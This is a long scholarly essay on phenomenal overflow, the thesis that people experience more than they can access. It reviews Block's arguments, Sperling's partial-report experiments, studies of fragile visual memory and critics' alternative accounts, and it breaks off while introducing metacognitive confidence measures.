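# Phenomenal overflow: evidence for experience outside focal attention

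## What overflow claims, and how attention comes into it

Phenomenal overflow is the thesis that people experience more than they can report, reason about or otherwise use at the time. Most of the evidence for it comes from vision. People who glance at a crowded display typically feel that they saw all of it, yet can name only a few of the things in it. Defenders of overflow think that this feeling is right and that the limit is on what people can name. Critics think that people experience only the few things they can name and a rough impression of the rest, or that they confuse what they could have looked at with what they saw. The dispute bears on what experience is, because several leading theories of consciousness tie experience to attention or to whether the rest of the brain can use the information.

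### Experience and access

The terms of the debate come from the philosopher Ned Block. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) argued that psychologists and philosophers regularly confuse two things that the word "consciousness" covers. One is phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. Block admitted that he could not define this without circularity and could only point to examples. The other is access consciousness. A state is access conscious if its content is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He gave speech the least weight so that chimpanzees could count as having access-conscious states. Most writers now call this availability cognitive access.

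Block's everyday example is the feel of a shirt on the neck. People go through most of the day without thinking about it. When someone mentions it, the feel moves from the background to the foreground, and the wearer can say whether the collar scratches. The wearer then clearly has both the experience and access to it. It is harder to tell whether the wearer felt the shirt a minute earlier. The feel may have been there all along without the wearer doing anything with it, or the skin may have been sending signals while the wearer felt nothing until they attended to the shirt. The wearer cannot find out by checking, because checking requires attention.

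Block used examples of brain damage to argue that access and experience could conceivably occur without each other. People with blindsight, which results from injury to the primary visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet reliably guess whether a line shown there was vertical or horizontal. Block did not count such guesses as access, since the patient cannot reason from the information or act on it without a prompt. He then imagined a patient who had learned to prompt himself, so that he simply knew about the line while still seeing nothing. This patient would have access without experience. For experience without access, Block imagined an animal that still has experiences although damage has destroyed its centres for reasoning and for the rational control of action. He used both cases to show what is conceivable and said that actual ones would be more controversial,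 whereas overflow is a claim about actual cases in healthy people.

The distinction is long-standing but has recently been questioned. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) prefer to treat the two as joint conditions for a single consciousness, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports a wider loss of confidence in the idea of two kinds. But Mudrik and colleagues agree that the concepts differ, which is enough to let us ask whether there is more of one than of the other.

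### Accessed, or merely accessible

"Poised" is ambiguous, because content might be ready for use now or only once the person attends to it. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block separated these senses using an existing model of the mind as a workspace. Perceptual systems supply representations to the workspace, and the systems that report, reason, decide and remember draw on them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had divided the brain's information into three kinds: information that can never enter the workspace, information that would enter if the person attended to it, and information that is already there. Block called content accessible in the narrow sense if it is already in the workspace, whether or not any system has used it yet. The broad sense also includes everything that attention could bring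 in. Here, "accessed" means accessible in the narrow sense, and "merely accessible" describes content that attention could bring into the workspace but that is not there yet.

Block identified the workspace with working memory, the small, durable store that supports report and reasoning. Neurons have to keep firing to maintain its contents, and it holds about four visual items, though each item can have several features, such as colour, size and orientation. The limit also appears in animals that report nothing. In an experiment that Block describes, Marc Hauser and colleagues let rhesus monkeys watch two people drop apple slices, one at a time, into two buckets. The monkeys went to the fuller bucket when the choice was three slices against four, but chose at random when it was three against eight, apparently because they couldn't keep eight slices in mind. For there to be overflow in the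 narrow sense, visual experience therefore has to include more than about four items.

The strength of the overflow thesis depends on what "access" means. If access meant the ability to report, overflow would be true but uninteresting, since people who have lost all language after a brain injury clearly still see and feel pain. In the narrow sense of access, the thesis is that people experience more than the handful of items now in the workspace, a claim that experiments can bear on. In the broad sense, the thesis is much stronger, because it requires experiences that no shift of attention could make reportable. Displays of letters don't support this stronger thesis, because a well-timed cue can make any of the letters reportable. In a commentary printed with Block's article, the philosopher Michael Tye widened access further. He held that a viewer who sees twelve letters has access to all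 twelve, even the ones the viewer cannot identify, because the viewer can wonder of each one "What is that letter?"

Block adopted the narrow version. In the 1990s he had inferred from the same kind of letter-display experiment that some experiences are inaccessible. This time he drew the more modest conclusion that the machinery of experience and the machinery of access must differ at least in part, because the machinery of experience has the greater capacity.

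Block said that the experiences at issue are broadly accessible, but he denied that everything broadly accessible is experienced, because attention can also amplify representations that everyone agrees are unconscious. *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness*, a study of how people detect changes, can therefore mislead when it presents him as linking experience with broad accessibility. By 2007 Block also granted that a person is in some thin sense aware of every experience they have, if only as one smiles one's own smile. He denied that the person must notice the experience, think about it or be able to use it, so *Methodological issues in consciousness research* needs qualifying where it states the overflow claim in a way that lets people have experiences "they are not aware of having".

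### Attention, and the two claims

Focal attention concentrates processing on a few items, places or features at the expense of others, as when a reader attends to one word or a party guest to one voice. Diffuse attention is the same resource spread thinly over a wide area, as when someone takes in a crowd without picking out a face. The difference matters for every case of "unattended" experience, because an experimenter who draws a person's focus to one spot may still leave some attention on the rest of the scene.

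People can also see finer detail than they can attend to piece by piece. Patrick Cavanagh and colleagues, whose measurements Block cites, found that at the centre of gaze people can tell a grating from plain grey when each line is little more than a sixtieth of a degree wide. To move attention from one line to the next, they need lines at least five to ten times as wide. At sizes in between, people see the stripes but cannot single one out. They experience detail without focal attention to each part, but they still attend to the grating as a whole, so this falls well short of experience without any attention. In Marisa Carrasco's experiments, which Block also discusses, a grating appeared higher in contrast when attention was drawn to its side of the screen. This does little to help those who deny overflow, because attention can influence experience without being required for it.

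The claim that there is experience without focal attention differs from the claim that there is experience without cognitive access. Writers often conflate the two, as Block did in 1995. He treated attending to the shirt and accessing its feel as a single event, and he supported experience without access by citing what William James had called "secondary consciousness", which was meant to include experience without attention. But attention and access can in principle combine in four ways.

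| Focal attention? | Access? | Example | What it would establish, if experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The word a person is reading aloud | Neither claim |
| Yes | No | A feature that early vision selects but does not pass on for general use | Experience without access |
| No | Yes | The variety of colours in rows of letters outside the attended row | Experience without focal attention |
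| No | No | The exact colour of one letter in those rows | Both claims |

The two middle rows of the table matter most, and both rest on points in Stazicker (2018), *Partial report is the wrong paradigm*. Some early visual processes meet the criteria psychologists standardly use to identify attention but do not make information available for report, planning and reasoning, so they are cases of attention without access. The evidence for access without focal attention comes from an experiment in which people had to remember letters from one row of a display and also judge whether the colours in some row were varied or similar. They were right 69 per cent of the time about the row they were concentrating on and 66 per cent about the others, where guessing would give 50. They could therefore report the variety of colours in rows that had at most a little of their attention.

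The claim that there is experience without focal attention does not entail that there is experience without access, or vice versa. The first inference needs the premise that people access only what they focus on, and the colour judgements count against that. The reverse inference needs the premise that whatever attention selects is accessed, which is false if early selection counts as attention. Some theorists reserve the word "attention" for processes that make information generally available, so for them any theory on which experience requires attention is also one on which it requires access. This follows from their definition, and evidence gathered under one definition may not apply under the other.

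### Specific and generic experience

Much also depends on how detailed the supposed experience is. In *Overflow, access, and attention*, his reply to 32 commentators, Block (2008) distinguished specific from generic experience. Suppose that a ring of small rectangles appears for half a second. A viewer's experience is generic if it includes only a ring of rectangles, and specific if it also includes the orientation of each one, upright or flat. With letters, the generic experience is that there are letters, and the specific one is that a particular letter is an A.

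The argument for overflow depends on people having specific experience of more than about four items. Generic experience is not enough, because people have access to it as well. Viewers who cannot name most of the letters can still say that they saw letters. Robert Van Gulick, another commentator, suggested that experience and access may match exactly, both detailed for a few items and sketchy for the others. He thought that only someone who pictures experience as a film screen would insist that a letter in experience must have a definite shape. Block also rejects that picture and accepts that an experience could leave details open, as an impressionist can paint a hand without settling how many fingers it has. But he holds that experience of these particular displays is specific, partly because viewers say that they read their answers off an impression they already had before the cue told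 them where to look. How far to trust these reports is one of the main points of disagreement.

However, a sketchy impression of things outside the focus of attention can still be an experience. If people have such experiences, that supports the first claim but doesn't affect the second.

### Which theories require attention

Global workspace theory holds that a content is conscious when the brain shares it across many systems at once. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* notes that at least some accounts of the theory make attention a prerequisite for consciousness. Jesse Prinz's attended intermediate-level theory includes attention in its definition of consciousness, which arises when attention makes perceptual representations at an intermediate level of abstraction available to working memory. Attention schema theory holds that the brain models its own attention,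 and that people take themselves to be aware of whatever the model represents as attended. Recurrent processing theory places experience in feedback loops between later and earlier sensory areas, so experience requires neither access nor the attention that serves access.

### Experienced, or only registered

Defenders and critics of overflow both accept that the visual system briefly holds detailed information about nearly all the letters in a display after it disappears, since otherwise a later cue could not help viewers report them. They disagree about whether that information was part of the viewers' experience before the cue.

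A patient known as G.K., whom Block discusses, illustrates the same difficulty more starkly. After a brain injury, G.K. can identify a single object on his left or right. When there are objects on both sides, the one on the right captures his attention, and he says that he sees nothing on the left. Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned him while a face was on the left. A brain region that responds to faces was almost as active when he denied seeing the face as when he reported it, so his visual system had certainly processed the face. Perhaps he experienced it but could not know that he did because he wasn't attending to it, or perhaps strong activity in that region is not enough for experience. He would deny seeing the face in either case. Each case offered as evidence for overflow raises the same question of whether the person experienced the unattended content at the time or the brain only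 registered it.

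## Letter displays cued after they vanish

Much of the argument over overflow concerns an experiment that measured memory. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, the psychologist George Sperling (1960) investigated people's impression, noted by many earlier researchers, that they have seen more of a display than they can name. Asking them what they saw does not settle whether they are right, because they have to answer from memory and may forget most of the letters before they can write them down.

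### From one row to the whole display

Five people each came for a dozen sessions. On every trial they looked at a cross, pressed a button and half a second later saw a card of symbols for 50 milliseconds, usually too briefly for them to move their eyes. The largest displays had three rows of four symbols, with two letters and two numbers in each row. In the first version of the task, called whole report, people wrote down every symbol they could and guessed when unsure. A symbol counted only if it was in the right place. People averaged about 4.3 correct symbols. Larger displays did not raise the average, and scores were much the same for exposures from 15 milliseconds to half a second.

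Sperling then asked people to write down only one row of the display, a method called partial report. As the light went off, a high, medium or low tone signalled the top, middle or bottom row. The order of the tones was random, so nobody knew which row to report until the display had gone.

With the twelve-symbol cards, people got about 3.04 of the four symbols in the cued row right. Each row was equally likely to be the one that mattered, so Sperling treated this score as a fair sample of the whole card and multiplied it by the number of rows:

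3.04 symbols per row × 3 rows ≈ 9.1 symbols available

The estimates for the five people ran from 8.1 to 11.0. In whole report of the same cards they had averaged 4.3.

An estimate of nine symbols means that people had information from all three rows. Someone who concentrated on the top row and ignored the others would get all four symbols right on a third of the trials and almost none on the rest, an average of 1.33. Multiplying that by three gives only the four symbols they actually took in. When the tone came late, some people did start to concentrate on one row, and Sperling encouraged them to prepare equally for every row.

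The advantage of partial report was brief. If the tone came just before the display, the estimate was 9.8 symbols out of twelve. If it came a second after the display, people got only 38 per cent of the row right, or about 4.6 symbols out of twelve, close to their whole-report score. In a separate test, showing a bright field straight after the letters roughly halved people's scores. Sperling concluded that people briefly keep a fading visual image of the display. Most viewers told him that the letters still looked readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after the light went off. Psychologists later named this large, short-lived store iconic memory.

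### Block's argument in steps

Block rested much of his 2007 case for overflow on this experiment and defended it against critics in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011). His argument has four premises:

1. People who see the display say that they saw all or nearly all of the letters, and we should believe them unless there is evidence against it.
2. After the display has gone, people can name three or four letters from whichever row the tone picks out, so detailed information about nearly all the letters survives until the tone.
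3. Before the tone, that information is already part of people's experience, so they see specific shapes in every row.
4. Only about four letters reach working memory.

It follows that people have specific experience of more letters than they access. In the 2011 article, Block uses a round figure of 3.5 letters per row, which gives 10.5 out of twelve rather than Sperling's 9.1. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because both figures are more than twice the whole-report score.

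Block compares access to a lottery in which any ticket could win but most must lose. He thinks that before the tone people see a definite shape in each position, but can apply only the general concept "letter" to most of these shapes, without recognising which letters they are.

One of Sperling's less famous results seems to fit this picture. He used the tone to tell people to write only the letters or only the numbers, instead of a particular row, and the estimate was just 0.2 of a symbol above whole report. We would expect such a small gain if people see shapes before they sort them into letters and numbers. But the instruction helped no more when he gave it well in advance, so the gain may have been small because it is hard to pick out symbols scattered across two rows.

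The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Block offers it as the best explanation of the first two, which are that people say they saw all the letters and that their brains hold the information that would make this true. Dehaene and Naccache, the workspace theorists, think people are misled about what they saw. They suggest that people assume they were seeing all the letters because they can see any letter they attend to, as someone might think a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they look.

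Block replied that people report seeing the whole array even when nobody asks them to pick out particular letters, so their impression does not come from noticing how easily they can retrieve each letter. He also cited an experiment in which Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues flashed twelve dots in a grid of 25 squares, paused, and flashed twelve more, leaving one square empty. People's success at finding the empty square correlated almost perfectly with how much the two flashes had looked like one complete grid, so their impression of what persisted was accurate. But a dot is only present or absent, while the dispute about letters is over whether people experience their exact shapes.

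### Letters of no particular shape

Someone could see every letter without seeing which letters they were, just as someone can see twelve animals on a hillside as twelve black dots. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011), doubts that most people who say they saw all the letters are distinguishing this generic experience from the specific experience of seeing which letters they were, so their reports support only the weaker claim that they had the generic one.

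Stazicker, Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett also hold some form of the generic view, on which the details of the letters stay in an unconscious store until the tone draws attention to a row. The letters in that row look like particular letters only after attention is drawn to them. The objection contradicts the third premise but is compatible with the first, second and fourth.

Block finds it hard to understand what such an experience would be like. If people saw a grid of letters before the tone, he asks, how could the letters have had no specific shapes? Critics point out that at the edge of vision people can see that something is moving without seeing its shape. Block answers that the brain has specialised circuits for motion, so the example does not show that people can see "letterness" on its own. However, on the generic view, the experience can still include some shape. People might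 see a letter's position, height and rough outline while their experience leaves open whether it is an E or an F. Block already grants that some experiences leave details open, so he needs a reason to think that this one does not.

He also argues that nobody has independent evidence of an unconscious store detailed enough to explain Sperling's results. He cites an experiment in which David Soto and colleagues showed people a grating, followed by a pattern that made it hard to see. People who said they had seen nothing could still compare its tilt with that of a second grating up to five seconds later, but they were right only slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is weak evidence about Sperling's task, because Soto's grating was barely visible and people had to remember it for seconds, whereas Sperling's letters were easy to see and the useful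 tones came almost at once. An unconscious trace of a clear display might be much stronger.

Block also relies on people's testimony that they read their answers off an image that was already there. Sperling's viewers did say that the letters remained readable. But Phillips points out that a visible afterglow and stored information behave differently. The longer a display stays on, the less time it seems to linger afterwards, yet the advantage of partial report is the same for exposures from 15 to 500 milliseconds. So people cannot simply be reading from the lingering image. They may still have seen every letter in detail while the display was on, but their success after the tone does not show that they did.

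### False letters in the uncued rows

Sid Kouider, Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues think people experience more than a vague grid but less than whole letters. According to their partial awareness hypothesis, a person can be aware of some levels of a stimulus and not others. On this view, people are aware of fragments such as strokes and curves in the uncued rows, and they think they saw letters because they expect letters.

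The researchers tested this by mixing false letters into a display like Sperling's. They showed three rows of four characters for half a second, followed by a masking pattern for 50 milliseconds and a tone that indicated which row people should report. On some trials, people then looked at a set of characters and clicked on the ones they thought had appeared anywhere in the display. Some displays contained a rotated or flipped letter, such as a backwards R, and others contained a "wingding", a symbol that looks nothing like a letter.

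People reliably recognised the wingdings in any row, but the altered letters only in the cued row. When an altered R had been in an uncued row, they sometimes clicked on a normal R. Block puts the rate of these errors at 10 to 15 per cent. Kouider and his colleagues infer that people had experienced the features that the real and altered letters share, and had filled in the rest. This inference also contradicts the third premise, and it weakens the first, since people who are sure they saw a normal R can be wrong.

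Block's strongest reply is that the experiment removed most of the effect it was meant to examine. The characters were low in contrast, and the mask disrupted iconic memory. People named only 1.47 of the four characters in the cued row, which gives 4.41 for the whole display, hardly more than working memory holds. Sperling's result needed explaining because his viewers could retrieve nine symbols. People in this experiment could not, so their experience of the other rows may also have been poorer.

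A further difficulty is that people clicked on the characters well after the tone, when they had already turned their attention to the cued row and the other rows may have faded. The overflow argument concerns what people experienced before the tone. Block adds that fragments could be enough for his argument. Someone whose experience does not distinguish an R from a backwards R might still be able to tell an R from every other letter, which is all partial report requires.

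Zhiwei Yang, in *Is Rich Phenomenology Fragmented?*, also favours rich experience but thinks Block concedes too much. Yang objects that Block calls the errors minor without explaining them, and that such errors are more common in similar experiments. Yang prefers to say that people experience complete letters and that something else causes the mistakes in their reports. This explanation is possible, but it needs evidence that the mistakes arise after the experience.

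Block's position is close to Kouider's. *Sid Kouider on Partial Awareness*, an account of a talk by Kouider, describes Block objecting that the two of them agreed, since he too thinks that people have a degraded experience of the uncued rows. The remaining dispute is whether the fragments are detailed enough to identify each letter. If they are, a modest version of the third premise still holds. Altered letters are a poor test of this, because a backwards R has all the strokes of a normal one. The wingdings don't help Block either, since people could report seeing them and therefore had access to them.

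### A tone that changes what people see

The figure of nine letters in Sperling's experiment comes from combining trials with different tones, and nobody named nine letters from a single display. On a trial with a high tone, people name letters from the top row, and we may grant that they experienced those letters. To add them to the letters from the other rows and treat the total as the number experienced, we have to assume that people would have experienced the same top-row letters if the tone had been low. Phillips rejects this assumption. He accepts that information about most of the letters was stored, but not that people experienced all of it on any one trial. His objection therefore blocks the step from the second premise to the third.

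Later events can change how people perceive earlier ones, an effect called postdiction, so the assumption is not safe just because the tone comes after the letters have gone. If a ring appears around the place where a disc was shown 50 to 100 milliseconds earlier, people may not see the disc at all. When two dots on a screen move towards each other, meet and move apart, people can see them either pass through each other or bounce. A sound makes people more likely to see a bounce, even if it comes 150 milliseconds after the dots meet. Some masking effects occur at delays of more than half a second. The benefit of Sperling's tone disappears after about 300 milliseconds, so postdiction could occur within that time.

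One explanation of postdiction is that the brain waits for further information before an experience occurs. If so, a high tone could lead people to experience specific letters in the top row and generic ones elsewhere, and a low tone could do the same for the bottom row. Each time, they would experience only about four specific letters. Phillips also considers a view on which the basic unit of experience lasts perhaps half a second and would include both the letters and the tone. There would then be no independent fact about what people experienced before the tone. He borrows the psychologist Max Coltheart's summary that "more is stored than can be retrieved".

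One objection to the waiting explanation is that people can respond to things they see in less time than the proposed delay. Phillips suggests that such quick responses may be automatic, or that some features reach experience sooner than others. The second suggestion fits the letter displays well, because people might see at once that there are letters and only later see which ones they are. Defenders of overflow have to hold instead that people saw nine or more specific letters and forgot most of them almost immediately. That is also possible, but they need a reason to prefer it.

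More direct evidence that a late cue can affect experience comes from *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception* (Sergent, Wyart and colleagues, 2013). The experimenters showed people a single, barely visible patch of stripes. After the patch disappeared, a visual cue drew attention either to where it had been or to the opposite side. People perceived the patch better when the cue was on the correct side. *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* (Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the cue helps determine whether people see the patch at all, rather than only improving their memory of it. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* found a similar benefit from sound cues, which are closer to Sperling's method.

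These findings make Phillips's account more plausible, but they do not show that it is true of Sperling's letters. The patches were barely visible, and the cue made the difference between seeing something and seeing nothing. Sperling's letters were clearly visible, so on his account the tone would have had to turn an experience of some letter or other into an experience of a K. The findings do not show that a tone can do that. A defender of overflow could also say that people weakly experienced the patch all along and that the cue let them notice it.

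Block discussed Phillips's article in 2011 but did not answer the point about postdiction. His appeal to testimony doesn't help much, because even if the tone shaped the experience, people would still feel that the letters they named had been there from the start. He could answer better by citing experiments where the cue comes a second or more after the display, which even Phillips thinks is probably too late for postdiction.

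### What the scores leave open

Sperling's experiment alone cannot show which of these accounts is right. They agree on what the visual system stores and differ only on what people experience, so they predict the same scores: about four symbols without a tone, about three from any cued row, and a rapid decline as the tone comes later. In *No watershed for overflow* (2016), Phillips concludes that nobody yet knows how to settle the question without relying on naive introspection.

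Block had already argued that a theory can be better without being the only one that fits the data. He objects to critics who treat unconscious images as the default and demand that he rule them out. This is fair, since the unconscious store is also a hypothesis. But the generic view also explains why people say they saw all the letters, and Block prefers his own explanation because of doubts about generic experience and unconscious detail that the experiment did not test. Some critics also question an assumption that both sides share. *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?* rejects the view that visual memory is a series of stores, each smaller than the last, and the contrast between iconic and working memory relies on that view.

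Sperling asked people to prepare equally for every row, so before the tone they attended to the whole display without concentrating on any one letter. After the tone, they focused their attention on a single row. Block, Kouider and Phillips all allow that people experience something in the other rows, whether specific shapes, fragments or generic letters. If they are right, people have experience outside focal attention, although it may still depend on the diffuse attention they gave to the display. Only Block adds that people experience more detail than they access.

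## Late cues, longer memories and confidence in what was seen

Sperling's tone helped people only if it came within a fraction of a second, soon enough that it might have changed what they saw. Later experimenters found that a cue still helped when they delayed it by a second or more. Their results suggest that people keep a good deal of visual detail for several seconds, much longer than iconic memory lasts.

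### Cues during a blank interval

In *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003) used a change-detection task. They showed people a display of rectangles, then a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then the display again, and asked whether a rectangle had changed orientation. People are very bad at noticing such changes. They did better when a cue during the grey interval marked where a change might occur, however late in the interval it came. A cue shown after the second display appeared did not help.

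If people had kept only four rectangles, a cue pointing to one of the others would not have helped. The natural explanation is that they still had information about many of the rectangles, and the second display overwrote whatever they had not yet picked out. In one version of the task, people could detect changes in size as well as orientation. Block stresses this result because it suggests they had kept something like an image of each rectangle.

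Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, varied when a cue appeared to measure how much people keep at each stage. They showed between 4 and 32 rectangles for a quarter of a second, and later a second display. The cue marked one position, and people said whether the rectangle there had changed. It came 10 milliseconds or one second after the first display vanished, or 100 milliseconds after the second appeared, when only working memory should be left.

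People in this task answer only "same" or "different", so their scores do not directly show how many rectangles they remember. Researchers estimate the number with a formula from the psychologist Nelson Cowan:

K = (h + r − 1) × N

N is the number of items shown, h is the share of changes people detect, and r is the share of unchanged trials on which they say that nothing changed. For someone who always guesses, h and r add to 1, so K is zero. Someone who sees eight rectangles, detects 85 per cent of the changes and is right on 90 per cent of the unchanged trials has a K of 6.

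People were nearly perfect even with 32 rectangles when the cue came earliest and the rectangles were white on a black background. They remembered about four when the cue came after the second display. When the cue came at one second, they remembered more than ten rectangles on top of the four or so in working memory. Sligte and colleagues attribute the extra items to a separate store, fragile memory.

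They had two reasons for separating fragile memory from iconic memory. Red rectangles on an equally bright grey background leave only a weak afterimage, and with these the estimate for the earliest cue fell. A flash of plain light before the earliest cue also removed the advantage of the white rectangles. Neither the colours nor the flash made any difference when the cue came a second later, so by then people were not relying on an afterimage. New rectangles in the same positions did erase fragile memory, even though people knew to ignore them, and scores fell to the level of working memory. Without interference, fragile memory faded steadily but still exceeded working memory four seconds after the display.

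One objection is that people remembered a few patterns of several rectangles each. Sligte and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating all the other rectangles between the two displays, so that any remembered pattern would seem to have changed on every trial. This precaution accounted for about 20 per cent of the late cue's advantage. They also tried letters, digits and astrological signs, which are hard to group, and people still remembered about twice as many with the late cue as with the cue after the second display.

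Two later experiments gave much lower estimates. Luca Simione and colleagues, in *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness*, showed eight rectangles in two colours. Botta, Martín-Arévalo and colleagues (2019), in *Does spatial attention modulate sensory memory?*, showed six letters for a tenth of a second. Both papers report percentages of correct answers, which are converted into the estimates below using Cowan's formula.

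| Experiment | Items shown | Cue within 100 ms | Cue after 1,000 to 1,200 ms | Cue after the second display appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sligte and colleagues | Up to 32 rectangles | Nearly all | More than 10 beyond working memory | About 4 |
| Simione and colleagues | 8 rectangles | 6.7 | 1.5 | Not tested |
| Botta and colleagues | 6 letters | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

In all three experiments people did worse as the cue came later, but the estimates of how much they remembered differ greatly. Practice explains some of this, since the ten people in the 32-rectangle experiment had trained for three hours, which raised their scores at every cue time. The estimate of 1.5 is odd because working memory alone should have given about four. Simione and colleagues suggest that their use of two colours kept people from grouping the rectangles. Timing may also have mattered. Their latest cue lasted a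 tenth of a second and the test followed at once, whereas Sligte and colleagues gave people about a second to use the cue. In the six-letter experiment no estimate reaches four, so the results show that earlier cues help, but not that people have a store larger than the usual estimate of working memory.

These experiments avoid Phillips's objection to Sperling because the cue can come so late, but they do not rule out the generic view. When the late cue comes, the screen is blank and the afterimage has gone. Fragile memory could be a record of what people experienced a second earlier, but people could also give the same answers from an unconscious record.

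### One store or several

Many psychologists doubt that fragile memory is a separate store. According to *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice*, researchers widely assume that late cues act within working memory. Souza and Oberauer, whose theory Botta and colleagues favour, propose that working memory holds some items more robustly than others, and that turning attention to an item after the display has gone makes it robust enough to survive the next image.

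This would be awkward for Block, whose argument needs a store larger than working memory. If the extra rectangles were in working memory all along, he would have to explain why people had not accessed them. He might answer that an item counts as accessed only when it is robust enough to use without a cue, but then whether people access an item becomes a matter of degree.

### Whether memory comes in whole items

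In *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?*, Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum raise a more basic doubt. They think the capacity of a store cannot be inferred from these scores, because Cowan's formula assumes a kind of memory that people probably do not have.

The formula supposes that exactly K of the N items enter memory. If the cue points to one of those items, the person answers correctly. If it points to any other, the person guesses "changed" with some probability g. This gives two equations:

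h = K/N + (1 − K/N) × g

r = K/N + (1 − K/N) × (1 − g)

Adding them removes g and leaves h + r = 1 + K/N, which rearranges into the formula. The derivation works only if memory has a fixed number of places, each item is either fully in memory or absent from it, and people never make mistakes about items they remember.

Gross and Flombaum cite evidence against each assumption. When Paul Bays and Masud Husain asked people to match a remembered colour on a colour wheel, the matches became less precise as the number of items grew. A memory that either has an item or lacks it should not become gradually less precise. Keshvari and colleagues found that K depends on how far an item turns between the displays, and is zero for some sizes of change. But the size of the change cannot affect how many items people stored before it happened. People also confuse an item with its neighbours, so they can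 get the answer wrong while remembering the display fairly well.

Gross and Flombaum prefer a graded account. Memory assigns each item a range of possible colours or orientations, some more probable than others, and the ranges widen as the display becomes more crowded. On this account, an early cue helps without giving access to a larger store. It reduces confusion about which item is in question, lets people disregard false signs of change in other items, and lets them protect the relevant item before the second display interferes with it.

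Gross and Flombaum treat Sperling's experiment in a similar way, unlike Block's other critics, who accept that viewers have stored the identities of nearly all the letters before the tone. Identifying letters from noisy signals gets much harder as their number grows. Two letters drawn from a set of 20 could be any of 400 pairs, while twelve letters allow about four quadrillion combinations. Gross and Flombaum suggest that the visual system can confidently identify only three to five letters at a time, and that the tone directs it to one row. On this view, on any given trial, nine letters were never identified, even unconsciously. People could still do well with any tone if the sensory signals needed to identify each row lasted until the tone sounded.

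This explanation is less convincing when the cue comes a second later. A flash of light had no effect on fragile memory, so this memory cannot consist of lingering signals from the eye. Something elsewhere in the visual system must preserve the orientation of whichever rectangle the cue picks out. Gross and Flombaum concede that their simplest proposal, a single visual memory, may seem implausible here, because people see a blank screen, a cue and another blank screen before they answer. Some psychologists, including Steven Luck and Edward Vogel, also still argue for a memory with a fixed number of places.

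The objection weakens the comparison of ten experienced items with four accessed ones, but not the finding that people do better with an earlier cue. A defender of overflow could take that finding to show that people experience the rectangles more precisely than they can later report them. Gross and Flombaum reply that experience might itself consist of definite samples drawn from the graded memory. If report drew on a separate sample, people could experience one thing and report another. But they write that "divergence is not overflow", since neither sample has to contain more than the other.

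### Attention before and after the display

Lamme believes that working memory requires attention and that iconic and fragile memory do not. In 2011 Vandenbroucke, Sligte and Lamme tested this by making it harder for people to attend to the display. In one experiment people could not predict when the display would appear, and in two others they had a demanding second task. This impaired working memory considerably but fragile memory only slightly. But Gross and Flombaum point out that the late cue directs attention to the right item, which may make up for a lack of attention earlier. Botta and colleagues add that attention still affected fragile memory, even if the effect was small.

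On some trials of their own experiment, a digit in the centre of the screen directed attention to one position before the six letters appeared. The later cue pointed to the same position on 62 per cent of these trials. On other trials, a question mark gave no indication of position. The 27 people in the analysis then said whether the cued letter had changed, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

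| Where attention went beforehand | Iconic memory | Fragile memory | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the tested letter | 86.6% | 85.8% | 85.5% |
| No particular place | 76.6% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| To another letter | 72.8% | 67.7% | 61.5% |

Attending to the right place improved all three kinds of memory, though it helped iconic memory least. In a second experiment, a brief thickening of one letter's frame drew attention automatically, and the benefit was about the same for all three.

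Pinto and colleagues, who include Lamme, had concluded from a similar design in 2017 that fragile memory needs no spatial attention. They reasoned that a late cue lets people draw on working memory as well as fragile memory. Misdirected attention lowered scores equally with late cues and with cues after the second display, so the whole loss could have occurred in working memory. Botta and colleagues also found no reliable difference between these losses, but they reject the reasoning because no condition measures fragile memory separately from working memory. Any loss can therefore be attributed to working memory, and no result could refute the claim that fragile memory needs no spatial attention.

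Simione and colleagues directed attention by colour instead of place. They showed four blue and four green rectangles, and the cue pointed to one colour on 80 per cent of trials. Favouring a colour made no reliable difference to memory when the cue came 17 or 200 milliseconds after the display. At 600 milliseconds, people remembered 2.5 of the four rectangles in the favoured colour and 1.8 of the four in the other. At 1,200 milliseconds, they remembered 1.2 and 0.3. The researchers conclude that attention affects fragile memory but not the iconic memory that precedes it.

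That conclusion is less well supported for iconic memory. With the earliest cue, people were over 91 per cent correct for both colours, so attention could hardly have improved their scores. Each of the 19 people also had only 20 trials per cue time with the less likely colour, and the statistical evidence favoured "no difference" by only about three to one at the first delay and two to one at the second. The researchers accept that attention to places might affect iconic memory even if attention to colours does not, and the experiment with letters indicates that attention to places does affect it.

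None of these results shows that visual memory requires focal attention. When the cue came quickly, people were right 73 per cent of the time about letters they had not expected to need. But they knew that the digit was often wrong, so they had good reason to spread some attention over the other letters. As Botta and colleagues note, people in all such tasks must at least attend to the region where the display will appear. The experiments are therefore evidence of visual memory outside focal attention, but not without any attention.

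### Knowing when one is right

A different approach is to ask people how sure they are. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence tracks whether their answers are correct. If two people each get half their answers right, but one is confident when right and doubtful when wrong while the other is equally confident throughout, the first has greater metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and a score of 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

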